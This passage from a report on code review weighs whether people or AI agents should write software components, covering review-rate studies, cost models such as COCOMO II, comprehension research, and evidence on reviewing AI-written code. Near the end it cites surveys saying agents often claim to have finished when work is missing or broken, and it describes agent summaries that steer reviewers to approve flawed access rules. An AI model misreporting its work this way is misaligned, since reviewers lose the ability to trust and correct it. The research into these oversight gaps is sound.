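Most companies have since dropped the meeting. Reviewers read changes on a screen and leave comments, as in the pull requests described earlier. The best-known numbers for this kind of review come from Cisco, and AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises them. For ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software before it went into the shared code. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines. The review tool recorded the hours, lines and defects automatically. Smart Bear Software, which made and sold the tool, also analysed the results, so it had a commercial interest in the findings.

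Reviewers found about 15 defects an hour. They found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review went above 200 lines, and the article calls 400 the absolute maximum. It recommends reading 300 to 500 lines an hour, and suggests that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code. It also advises stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

These limits may be sensible, but the data support them less firmly than the article suggests. Reviewers may find fewer defects per line in large changes because they are tired, or because large changes contain fewer defects per line. *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?* (McCann, 2004) found that the smallest classes in two Java projects had the most revisions per line, which is consistent with the second explanation. Similarly, clean code could cause fast reading, because a reviewer who finds nothing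 wrong has nothing to write down and finishes sooner.

The time limit has even weaker support. The article derives a one-hour maximum from its other two limits, 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour, but someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour obeys both and takes two hours. A better reason is the general experience that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. Fagan similarly advised meetings of at most two hours, and no more than two a day, because inspectors found fewer errors beyond that and recovered after doing something else for a while.

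Cisco's developers don't seem to have kept to these limits. Their reviews averaged 1,280 lines each (3.2 million lines over 2,500 reviews), more than three times the maximum, though a few enormous reviews could account for much of that. Smart Bear's longer account, the book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, reports that 61% of a sample of 300 reviews found no defects. Some of those changes presumably had no defects to find, but nobody knows how many.

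In about 15% of reviews, the code's author had added notes for the reviewers beforehand, and these reviews found almost no defects. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. This shows that the reviewers were paying attention, but not how many defects they missed.

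### The cheapest reading speed

A reviewer who slows down spends more hours but misses less. McCann worked out where the balance lies. The model assumes that the share of defects an inspection misses rises in proportion to reading speed. Leaving out costs that don't depend on speed, and changing McCann's letters to avoid a clash with those used earlier, the cost per line is

k/r + d × m × r × T

where r is the number of lines read per hour of preparation, k the total inspection hours (preparation and meeting) for each hour of preparation, d the number of defects per line, m the share of defects missed for each line per hour of speed, and T the extra hours it takes to deal with a defect in testing instead of at inspection. Reading faster makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

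r = √(k / (d × m × T))

McCann's example uses simulated data modelled on a Lockheed Martin project, with k = 4, d = 0.04, m = 0.00075 and T = 16. Total hours are lowest at an inspection speed of about 91 lines an hour. At that speed, inspecting a thousand lines takes 44 hours and finds 93% of the 40 defects, and the three or so that escape add another 44 hours in testing. At 300 lines an hour, inspection takes 13 hours, but 9 defects escape and add 144 hours in testing, so the total rises from 88 hours to 157.

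The best speed changes slowly with T because of the square root. If T rises to 36 hours, roughly McCann's figure for defects that survive until release testing, the best speed falls only to 61 lines an hour. With McCann's other numbers, Cisco's recommended 300 to 500 lines an hour would be right only if each escaped defect added half an hour to an hour and a half of work. A typo in a settings page may add that little, but a defect in an access policy is unlikely to.

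The 93% is a share of the defects that inspection and testing eventually found, so the true share is lower if both missed any. The straight-line relation between speed and misses also comes from only one project. The formula is useful mainly for showing what a team would have to measure. Of these, m is the difficult one, because someone has to find out what the reviewers missed. If defects in AI-written code are twice as easy to miss at any given speed, the best speed in this example falls from 91 lines an hour to 65, and the total cost rises by about 40% even though the code has no more defects.

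### Why a high hourly yield can be bad news

The number of defects a reviewer finds in an hour is the number of lines read, times the defects per line, times the share of those defects that the reviewer notices. Only that share measures how good the review was, because a reviewer can also find many defects an hour when the code is bad.

In the earlier 400-line example, the human author's code starts with 4 defects and the AI's with 8, and a review pass takes two hours. If reviewers find half the defects in the first pass, they find one an hour in the human's code and two an hour in the AI's. They look twice as productive on the AI's code, but they leave twice as many defects behind. If the AI's defects are harder to see and reviewers find only a quarter of them, they find one an hour in both. A manager who tracked defects found per hour would then see no difference, although 2 defects remain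 in the human's code and 6 in the AI's.

Something like this happened at Lucent, where inspections found a median of 18 defects per thousand lines in the first part of the project and 10 in the rest. Porter and colleagues offer several explanations, including that developers could test later code more thoroughly before anyone inspected it. If so, the yield fell partly because the code was better by the time it was inspected. At JPL, the fitted trend shows about six times as many defects per page in requirements documents as in code, a difference that reflects the documents more than the reviewers.

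| Study | Defects found per person-hour | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan, Aetna program | 1.3 to 2.1 | 82% of known errors, design and code inspections together |
| Basili and Selby, professionals reading | 3.3 | About 60% of known faults |
| Kelly, Sherif and Hops, all documents | 0.9 | Not measured |
| Porter and colleagues | About 0.5 | Not measured |
| AgileConnection, Cisco | About 15 | Not measured |

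Cisco's figure is high partly because it counts one person reading at a desk rather than a meeting with four colleagues. Cisco's reviewers also logged whatever they considered a defect, while Porter and colleagues counted only problems that would affect how the program ran. At 300 to 500 lines an hour, 15 defects an hour means 30 to 50 per thousand lines, at least two and a half times what Lucent's inspectors found.

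The experiment with known faults is the most useful for the break-even comparison. Its professionals took an average of 2.75 hours over programs that averaged 234 lines, or about 85 lines an hour, and readers found about 60% of the faults. If the 400-line example uses those figures instead of 200 lines an hour and 50%, the human route takes 26 hours and the AI route takes 21. If reviewers find only half as large a share of the AI's defects, 30%, the AI route takes 40 hours. The faster route in each case is the same as before, but the AI's advantage falls from 8 hours to 5 and its possible disadvantage rises from 4 hours to about 14. Whether an AI's defects are harder to see therefore matters more when reviewers read slowly.

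### What reviewers notice

Of the issues recorded in Lucent's inspection meetings, 60% concerned readability or coding style, 22% were false alarms, and 18% were true defects. Only 13% of the issues that reviewers raised while preparing alone turned out to be true defects. Porter and colleagues suggest leaving style to automatic tools.

Modern review has a similar balance. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller et al., 2014) classified the changes people made in response to review and found that about three quarters dealt with maintainability and a quarter with how the program behaved. The maintainability changes are useful because colleagues will have to read the code later, but only a minority of the comments help an organisation decide whether a component is safe to release.

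Security flaws are harder to find because the code usually does everything its users expect. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so someone would have had more reports to check.

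In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them with several years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly. Many who missed the vulnerability at first found it once the researchers warned them it was there. Sixty people, about four in ten, still couldn't find it, so another ordinary reading probably wouldn't have helped them.

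How many defects reviewers find depends heavily on what they are looking for. In a second experiment with 150 participants, *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security raised the chance of detection about eightfold. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain. In experiments on requirements documents in *A Family of Empirical Studies*, reviewers with a step-by-step procedure for one kind of defect found more of that kind than reviewers with a general checklist, and just as many of the others. An organisation that reviews an access policy should therefore ask at least one person to look only for ways to get in, rather than rely on a general review to find them.

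### When the author is an AI

All of these reviewers read code written by people, and most could ask the author what it meant. In Fagan's inspections the coder attends the meeting, and at Cisco authors answered comments line by line. The exception is Basili and Selby's experiment, in which reviewers had only a specification and uncommented code. They still found about 60% of the faults, so reviewers can do reasonably well on programs of a few hundred lines without being able to question the author.

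Limits on reading speed and concentration come from the reader, so they should also apply to AI-written code. The share of defects found is less likely to carry over, because it depends on which defects the code contains. Across all the groups in Basili and Selby's study, readers found 71% of the faults in calculations but only 21% of those in the use of data structures, though the second figure is rough because the programs contained only three such faults. If an AI makes fewer calculation mistakes but just as many data mistakes, its code will have fewer defects, but reviewers will find a smaller share of them.

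Reviewers may read an agent's code less carefully once they see that it has passed its tests, just as NASA's developers read less effectively when they expected testing to catch their mistakes. At Cisco, developers' notes on their own code may have helped because writing them made the developers notice their errors. Writing an explanation may not help an agent in the same way, and a reviewer who checks the code only against that explanation will miss whatever both leave out.

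Attention also limits how much code people can review. If a reviewer can read carefully for four hours a day, the most that Fagan's schedule allows for meetings, they can cover 1,600 lines at 400 lines an hour, or about 365 at McCann's rate of 91. An organisation with more reviewers can cover more code, but Lucent's results suggest assigning two to each component and the others to different code.

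## What it costs to understand code someone else wrote

A reviewer can find most of the defects in a component and still not know it well enough to repair or extend it. Those tasks require a correct understanding of what the code does and why. The case for having a person write the code depends partly on how long people take to gain that understanding from finished code.

### How much working time goes into comprehension

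*Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) followed 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks, on seven projects of 300,000 to 11 million lines of code. Over 3,148 working hours, the developers spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigation (searching and moving between files or web pages), 5% on editing and 13% on other things.

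These figures come from a program that logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in code editors, browsers and document readers, and grouped events less than a second apart into bursts. It counted bursts of typing as editing and clicks through a list of files as navigation. Comprehension included inspecting a program's output and moving the mouse slowly over text without clicking, which people often do as they read. It also included every pause of between one second and five minutes, assuming that someone who stops typing for more than a second has started to think. As a check, two developers went through four hours of video each and labelled what they had been doing. Their labels matched the program's totals to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

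The method comes from Minelli, Mocci and Lanza (2015), in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*. They logged about 200 hours of work by 18 developers using Pharo, a programming environment for the language Smalltalk, and concluded that understanding took about 70% of the time and editing 5%. Pauses longer than a second made up 94% of the time counted as understanding. They admit that a developer who pauses may be looking at a phone, but they also left out time spent in other programs, probably including some spent reading documentation, and they expect the two errors to roughly cancel. More than half of the 738 sessions came from one developer.

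A bigger problem here is that a pause to plan the next line looks the same as a pause to understand the last one. The Pharo developers were also working on their own projects, so they had probably written much of the code they were trying to understand. Neither 58% nor 70% therefore measures how long it takes to learn someone else's code. Xia and colleagues recorded a good example of this but excluded it from their averages as an outlier. A developer who had just joined a project worked 96 hours in the two weeks to get to know it, compared with a median of 37.

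Typing accounts for only about 5% of the work in the logs. If a human author takes 12 hours to write the 400-line component from the earlier example, that is 36 minutes, so an AI that only typed faster would save very little. AI saves hours because it also does much of the reading and thinking, and the saving lasts only if people don't have to do the same reading and thinking later.

Xia and colleagues found that developers spent a larger share of their time understanding code when maintaining released software than when building new software, and senior developers spent a smaller share than junior ones. To find the causes of long sessions, they replayed 200 in which someone had spent more than 20 minutes understanding code. Comments were missing or inadequate in 46% of these sessions, documents were missing or unclear in 40%, and names were meaningless in 38%. One method read five files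 under the names "br1" to "br5", and developers kept scrolling back to see which was which.

An AI can add comments and sensible names at almost no cost, so an organisation could make these causes much rarer. But five of the ten developers the researchers interviewed also blamed unfamiliarity with the business the software served, and an engineer won't learn from good names how, for example, a stock exchange settles trades.

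Measurements of developers using AI tools are newer and rougher. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks by hand, so they didn't have to guess what a one-second pause meant. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, and a larger share reviewing the AI's output, writing prompts and waiting. Some of the reading had therefore moved from the existing code to the AI's answers. Their screens also showed no activity for a somewhat larger share of the time, but a recording can't show whether they were thinking or taking a break.

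AI can also make code easier to understand. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes engineers who use coding agents largely in unfamiliar code, where much of the work is understanding the software before changing it. In the same survey, 55% of 299 respondents said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. This material wasn't limited to code, and some of their suspicions could have been wrong.

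### Adapting unfamiliar code or writing it anew

Software companies faced a similar choice long before AI when deciding whether to adapt an existing component or write a new one. COCOMO II, a standard method for estimating software effort, has a formula that converts adapted code into the number of new lines that would take the same effort (USC Center for Software Engineering, *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*, 2000). If adapting 1,000 lines takes half as much work as writing them, they count as 500 new lines.

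The calculation begins with the share of the work that engineers have to redo:

AAF = 0.4 × DM + 0.3 × CM + 0.3 × IM

DM is the percentage of the design they change, and CM the percentage of the code. IM is the effort of integrating and testing the adapted code, as a percentage of what new software of the same size would need. The cost of adapting the code, as a fraction of the cost of writing it anew, is then

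[AA + AAF × (1 + 0.02 × SU × UNFM)] / 100 if AAF is 50 or less

[AA + AAF + SU × UNFM] / 100 if AAF is more than 50

AA is the effort of assessing whether the code fits its new purpose, from 0 for no assessment to 8 for extensive tests and documentation. SU measures how hard the code is to understand, from 10 for well-structured, self-explanatory code to 50 for tangled code without documentation. UNFM is the reader's unfamiliarity with the code, from 0 for someone who works with it every day to 1 for someone who has never seen it. Because the formula multiplies SU by UNFM, even very bad code adds no effort for understanding if the reader already knows it.

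Suppose engineers redo 20% of the design, 30% of the code and all of the integration testing. AAF is then 8 + 9 + 30 = 47. If the code is as hard to follow as the scale allows, the reader has never seen it, and the assessment is extensive, adapting the code takes (8 + 47 × 2) / 100 = 1.02 times the effort of writing it anew, even though 70% of the code is unchanged. With clear code and a somewhat familiar reader, the same changes take (8 + 47 × 1.08) / 100, or about 0.59 times the effort.

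| Code | Reader | SU | UNFM | Cost compared with writing anew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to follow | Has never seen it | 50 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Hard to follow | Somewhat familiar | 50 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| Clear | Has never seen it | 10 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Clear | Somewhat familiar | 10 | 0.4 | 0.59 |

Making the code clearer reduces effort more here than making the reader more familiar with it, and once the code is clear, familiarity matters little. The formula also gives the AAF above which rewriting the code from scratch takes less effort than adapting it. That threshold is 46 for a newcomer to the worst code and 88 for a somewhat familiar reader of clear code.

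In the 1.02 case, the redone work accounts for 47 points, understanding for another 47 and assessment for 8. An agent can now do much of the redone work. If it did all of it, and a person still had to assess and understand the component, the person's share would be 55% of the effort of writing it anew. With clear code and the somewhat familiar reader, it would be 12%. (The manual predates coding agents, so this split is only a rough way to adapt it.)

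The human route takes 18 hours in the 400-line example, so these shares come to about 10 hours and 2 hours. The AI route leaves eight hours for teaching an engineer the code. It is clearly faster if the teaching takes two hours, but ten is too close to eight to show which route is faster, particularly as some of that time overlaps with reading that reviewers do anyway. An organisation that wants its engineers to understand AI-written components might therefore do better to insist on clear code than to have people write the components.

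All this describes the trade-off in general terms but doesn't give today's rates. The center fitted the main constants in COCOMO II to 161 projects from 2000 or earlier, when people wrote the code. The ratings for understanding are subjective, and the manual advises organisations to calibrate the method to their own data.

The cost of small changes is especially uncertain. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, an earlier account of the method, added the full SU increment as soon as anyone modified the code. If engineers redo 5% of the work on the hardest code to understand, after an extensive assessment, the earlier formula puts the cost at 63% of writing the code anew, while the 2000 formula puts it at 18% for a complete newcomer. Both accounts cite the same NASA data in support.

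### Small changes to NASA's code

Those data came from Richard Selby's analysis of reused modules at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory. Even reusing a module unchanged cost about 5% as much as writing a new one, because engineers had to find it, assess it and fit it in. Small modifications raised the cost out of proportion to their size.

The USC Center for Software Engineering gives two reasons. Engineers must understand a module before they can change any of it, and the manual cites an older estimate that understanding takes 47% of the effort in software maintenance. They must also check that the module still works with its neighbours. If a system has m modules that all connect to each other, and engineers change k of them, the number of connections to check is

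k × (m − k) + k × (k − 1) / 2

If ten modules all connect to each other, there are 45 connections. Changing one module means checking 9 of them, and changing two means checking 17, so changing a fifth of the modules requires 38% of the checks. In real programs, modules seldom all connect to each other, and a better structure leaves fewer connections to check.

*Enabling reuse-based software development of large-scale systems* (Selby, 2005) compared 2,954 modules from 25 NASA systems. Each fault took the most effort to find and fix in modules where engineers had revised at least a quarter of the code, more even than in new modules. The slides *Systems and Software Design Principles for Large-Scale Mission-Critical Embedded Products* (Selby, 2008) give the average number of faults for each kind of module.

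| Origin of the module | Modules | Faults per module |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1,629 | 1.28 |
| Revised by 25% or more | 205 | 1.18 |
| Revised by less than 25% | 300 | 0.58 |
| Reused unchanged | 820 | 0.02 |

Heavily revised modules had nearly as many faults as new ones, so the engineers gained little reliability by starting from existing code. The remaining faults were also harder to deal with. If AI-written code behaves similarly, a reviewer who rewrites a quarter of a component by hand might have found it easier to start over.

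NASA's engineers didn't choose which modules to revise at random, though. The modules they reused unchanged were small, had few connections to other modules and contained many comments, so they would probably have had few faults anyway. The engineers may also have made major revisions mostly where the job was hard.

We also can't assume that an AI's component takes little effort to use just because nobody needs to modify it. The COCOMO II formula drops the understanding term for unchanged code, and even with the most extensive assessment and full integration testing, it puts the effort at only 38% of writing the code anew. But reusing a module without understanding it is safe in large part because the module has already worked in earlier systems, as NASA's reused modules had, and a component that an AI has just written has no such record.

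### Whether writing teaches more than reading

Naur's case for human authors requires both that reading code takes a lot of effort and that writing it teaches something reading doesn't, or teaches it faster. There is little evidence on the second point. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reviewed 95 code comprehension experiments from an earlier survey and found none that measured how well people understood code they had written themselves.

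*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. All of them could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

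The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The gap in scores was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors. The median in that group was three, compared with one in the AI group. Many errors were typos, but some came from misusing the library, such as never waiting for a background function to run, and fixing those required learning how Trio works. Debugging skill matters when deciding whether a person or an AI should write a component that an engineer may have to fix in an emergency.

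Typing the code made no noticeable difference. Nine people pasted in the AI's code and nine retyped it by hand, and their quiz scores were about the same. What people did with their minds seems to have mattered much more, judging by the screen recordings:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
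| Came to rely on it during the second task | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, then wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The two people with the best scores let the AI write the code and then questioned the AI until they understood the result. So people can understand code well without writing it, but these two took 24 minutes, while people without AI averaged 23. Others who had the AI write everything saved three and a half minutes and learned much less. On this small task, the time that AI saved was roughly the time it takes to understand the code.

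The groups had only two to seven people each, and participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results support only tentative conclusions. Curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions and also done well on the quiz regardless of how they used the AI.

### What the experiment can't show about experts

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. But all of them were beginners with Trio, so this wasn't a study of experts in the relevant sense. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people who already have a skill from people still forming it, and counts a professional learning an unfamiliar library as a learner.

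An engineer who has maintained a company's scheduler for five years already knows why it works as it does. If the engineer asks an AI to add a part, they have to learn only how that part fits in. In COCOMO II terms, their unfamiliarity is near zero, so understanding the code takes little effort. Shen and Tamkin's experiment can't show how much such a person loses by not writing the new part. It also lasted only about an hour, so it can't show whether the engineer would still know the scheduler as well after five more years of leaving the writing to an AI.

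The quiz also tested participants' knowledge of the Trio library rather than their own programs, and no participant studied a finished program that a colleague had written. Participants earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it at work the next day.

They also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, since people are even less involved in the work. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a study by Balepur and colleagues that supports this. Among 54 students who built a website, those with a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those with a chatbot. But every student had some kind of AI, so the result doesn't show how either group would compare with people who wrote the site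 by hand.

Organisations can't assume that the people who finish a piece of work understand it. Qiao and Shihab (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had students use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to change an unfamiliar program. Students who completed the task did not reliably understand the code. After writing some code, those who understood it better went back to look at code 4.7 times as often as the others, though careful students may simply be more likely both to look back and to understand. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten experienced developers use Copilot on code that was new to them, and scored their results and their explanations separately. The kinds of developer who most often asked Copilot to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves.

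An organisation that needs someone to understand an AI-written component could therefore test that understanding directly, by asking an engineer to explain the component, predict what a change would do, and find a planted defect without AI. The cost of using AI should include the hours the engineer needs to understand the component well enough to pass. For a fair comparison, the organisation should give the same test to people who wrote similar components by hand, since they may remember less than they think.

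## Whether AI-written code is harder to check than a colleague's

Berry and Spinellis expect reviewers to do worse on an AI's code than on a colleague's. The AI's code might contain more defects, which would raise D in the break-even comparison. Its defects might be harder to see, which would lower p, the share that one review pass finds. Or people might read the code differently because they know an AI wrote it, which could affect both p and the hours each pass takes.

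### How many defects AI-written code contains

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The AI-generated code was simpler and more repetitive than the human-written code but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The models that generated it are now well out of date.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports a less clear ranking. The human-written Python had 429,247 defects, more than the code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek-Coder but fewer than the code from Qwen2.5-Coder. These defects are warnings from Pylint, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns without running the code. It can flag code that works correctly, such as a class with too few public methods. Leaving out one common group of warnings cuts the human total to about 227,000, roughly the same as ChatGPT's, so the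 ranking depends on which warnings are counted.

Another widely repeated figure comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. According to its December 2025 report, which *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists, AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human code. Many of those issues may concern only readability or style, though, as they did at Lucent.

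*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, drawn in equal numbers from the same periods of each project. To find which had introduced bugs, the researchers searched for later changes with words such as "bug" or "fix" in their descriptions and traced the repaired lines back to their origin. In every period, agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to have introduced a bug, but the difference was negligible.

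He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. When developers started using AI, the share of their pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise. In the week or two after merging an AI-written change, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

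Both studies count defects that remained after review, which is closer to E than to D. Reviewers may have had to remove more defects from the AI's code to reach the same result. That is less likely at He and colleagues' company, where human review became rarer over the same period, although AI reviewers may have made up for the lost human review. People also tend to give agents easier work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that people used agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured tasks such as documentation and updating dependencies. Neither method can count defects that nobody has noticed.

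Even so, the 400-line example may overestimate the AI's defects by assuming it leaves twice as many as the person. This assumption matters most under Harel and Kantorowitz's rule, which made the human route faster. If the AI and the person each leave four defects, the AI route takes 16 hours and the human route 26. The two routes take equal time when the AI's code starts with about 1.6 times as many defects as the person's.

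### Whether the defects are harder to see

Some defects are hard to see because each line looks right, and the reviewer has to think of a case the author forgot. For example, a function that averages a product's ratings may work for every product that has ratings but divide by zero for one that has none.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* describes an analysis by Tambon and colleagues of 333 bugs in Python code from AI models. The most common were misreadings of the request and missing corner cases like the one above, and developers rated these the hardest to find and fix. But some of the models were early ones, such as CodeGen, and people forget corner cases too. The analysis had no matching set of bugs from human-written code, so it can't show that bugs in AI-written code are harder to spot.

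Developers who work with current agents find the agents' code hard to check. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of these developers in August and September 2026. Of those who answered the question about difficulties in review, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% found it hard to review large changes or changes to several files. Only 2% said that reviewing an agent's code was generally not challenging. Respondents also said that agents often produced plausible but incorrect output (39%) or claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken (41%).

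These opinions can't be converted into a detection rate, because developers know about the problems they eventually found but not the ones they missed. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask the same developers how hard it was to review their coworkers' code, which Braz and colleagues found can be very hard too.

In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. That is mainly a complaint about quantity. More code leaves less time for each component, and hurried reviewers will miss more, but the volume doesn't make a given component harder to check.

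Size and complexity are more direct reasons to expect a lower p. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. If agents write more complicated code than people do, reviewers will probably miss more of its defects.

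The evidence on whether AI-written code is harder to check than a colleague's is mixed. Cotroneo and colleagues found AI-written code simpler, and repetitive code is in one way easier to review, because a line that breaks the pattern stands out. But 41% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said agents often over-engineered their solutions, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. At He and colleagues' company, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. Both are well below 200 lines, the size above which Cisco's reviewers reported fewer defects per line.

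The best evidence that AI-written code is no harder to understand is a controlled experiment that He and colleagues cite. Developers changed code that other people had written with an AI, and the researchers found no evidence that it was harder to maintain. If AI-written code were generally harder to follow, the developers should have had more trouble changing it. But the AI didn't write the code alone, and a developer can successfully extend a function without noticing that it fails on an empty list.

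Agents may also make review easier by writing more tests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* cites an analysis by Hora and colleagues of more than 48,000 commits (saved sets of changes) by agents. The analysis found that 23% of agents' commits changed test files, compared with 13% of people's. Tests show a reviewer which cases the author considered, so a forgotten case should be easier to notice.

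A long list of passing tests can give false comfort. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI-written tests that run and pass still catch fewer faults than tests written by people. Agents also use mocks, which are simple stand-ins for other parts of the system, more heavily than people do. A test of an access policy might replace the staff directory with a mock that always reports the right department. The test would then pass even if the policy misread the real directory.

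### How people read code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how believing that an AI wrote the code affects reviewers. They recruited 32 practitioners with an average of seven years' experience from 20 organisations in two European countries. Each practitioner reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. The code came from versions of two popular open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all of it.

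In two of the four files, one or two passages carried a label saying they were AI-generated. The label gave the name of a fictional tool, a date, and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers rotated the labels, so some participants saw a passage with its label and others saw it without.

An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at each passage. They looked longer at labelled code, especially where it was complex. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage, and 5 seconds (about a third) longer on a six-line passage with nested conditions. The label made little difference on short, simple passages.

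Participants' eye jumps stayed the same length. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Many participants believed they had read it more thoroughly.

However, jump length is only a rough measure of thoroughness. Someone who pauses longer on a line may be thinking harder about it, and Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reviewers who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs. Their own experiment can't settle this because, although they planted faults in all four files, they didn't measure whether anyone found them. They also told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed.

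The prompt in the label may also account for some of the extra time. Fourteen participants said they had used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of what the code did. People might also spend longer checking a colleague's code if it came with a written requirement. Because people wrote all the code in the experiment, it shows only the effect of the label. Code written by an AI could be easier or harder to check than the code these participants saw.

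Even if the label made every review pass in the 400-line example take 60% longer, with no change in what reviewers found, the AI route would still be faster. It would take 14.8 hours instead of 10, compared with 18 for the human route.

A label can also change what people look for. Twelve of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to check its style and consistency, and those who trusted it less concentrated on its logic. One game developer assumed that a person probably had a reason for writing strange code, but was suspicious of equally strange code from an AI. Such suspicion could raise p, while a trusting reviewer who checks only the style may lower it.

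Labels unrelated to AI also shift reviewers' attention. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six Java patches, some attributed to a senior developer paid $100 an hour and others to a junior paid $40. The students distributed their attention differently but performed about equally well. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, telling developers that a revision came from an AI had no clear effect on whether they accepted it. A label alone therefore seems unlikely to change p much.

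Reviewers describe a bigger change when asked directly. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% reported less initial trust in an AI's pull request than in a person's. If they were still unsure about part of a change and had no time to verify it, 44% said they would typically block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a person's. They also said they were more likely to rewrite part of the difficult logic themselves as a check when an AI had written it. If a small component is mostly difficult logic, a reviewer who does this has done much of the work of writing it by hand. But these are self-reports, and the participants in the eye-tracking experiment weren't very good at judging their own behavior.

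### Automation bias and the agent's own summary

Reviewers who say they distrust AI can still rely on it too much. Psychologists distinguish two errors that automation bias causes. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system didn't point it out, as when a reviewer sees that all the tests passed and never asks what happens when an employee changes department. In an error of commission, someone follows the system even though the evidence contradicts it, as when a reviewer hasn't found a permissions check in the code but accepts the agent's statement that there is one.

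Much of the evidence comes from other fields. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that its main source on automation bias under time pressure studied pathologists, so applying the results to code review is an analogy. In a more closely related experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but they had to decide whether the AI's suggestions were safe.

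An agent usually delivers its code with a summary of what the code does and why. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examine how these summaries affect review inside an AI lab in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used a safety-engineering method for finding ways that ordinary work can lead to harm even when no single part has failed.

One pattern they identify is "rationale-anchored review". The reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, then confirms that the code matches it instead of working out independently whether the code is right. They expect this to affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time.

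Suppose the specification says that managers may read their own team's files. An agent writes a rule that lets any manager read any team's files, and summarises it as "managers can read team files". A reviewer who starts with the summary looks for a check that the user is a manager, finds one and approves the change. They would be more likely to ask whose team the files belong to if they started with the specification.

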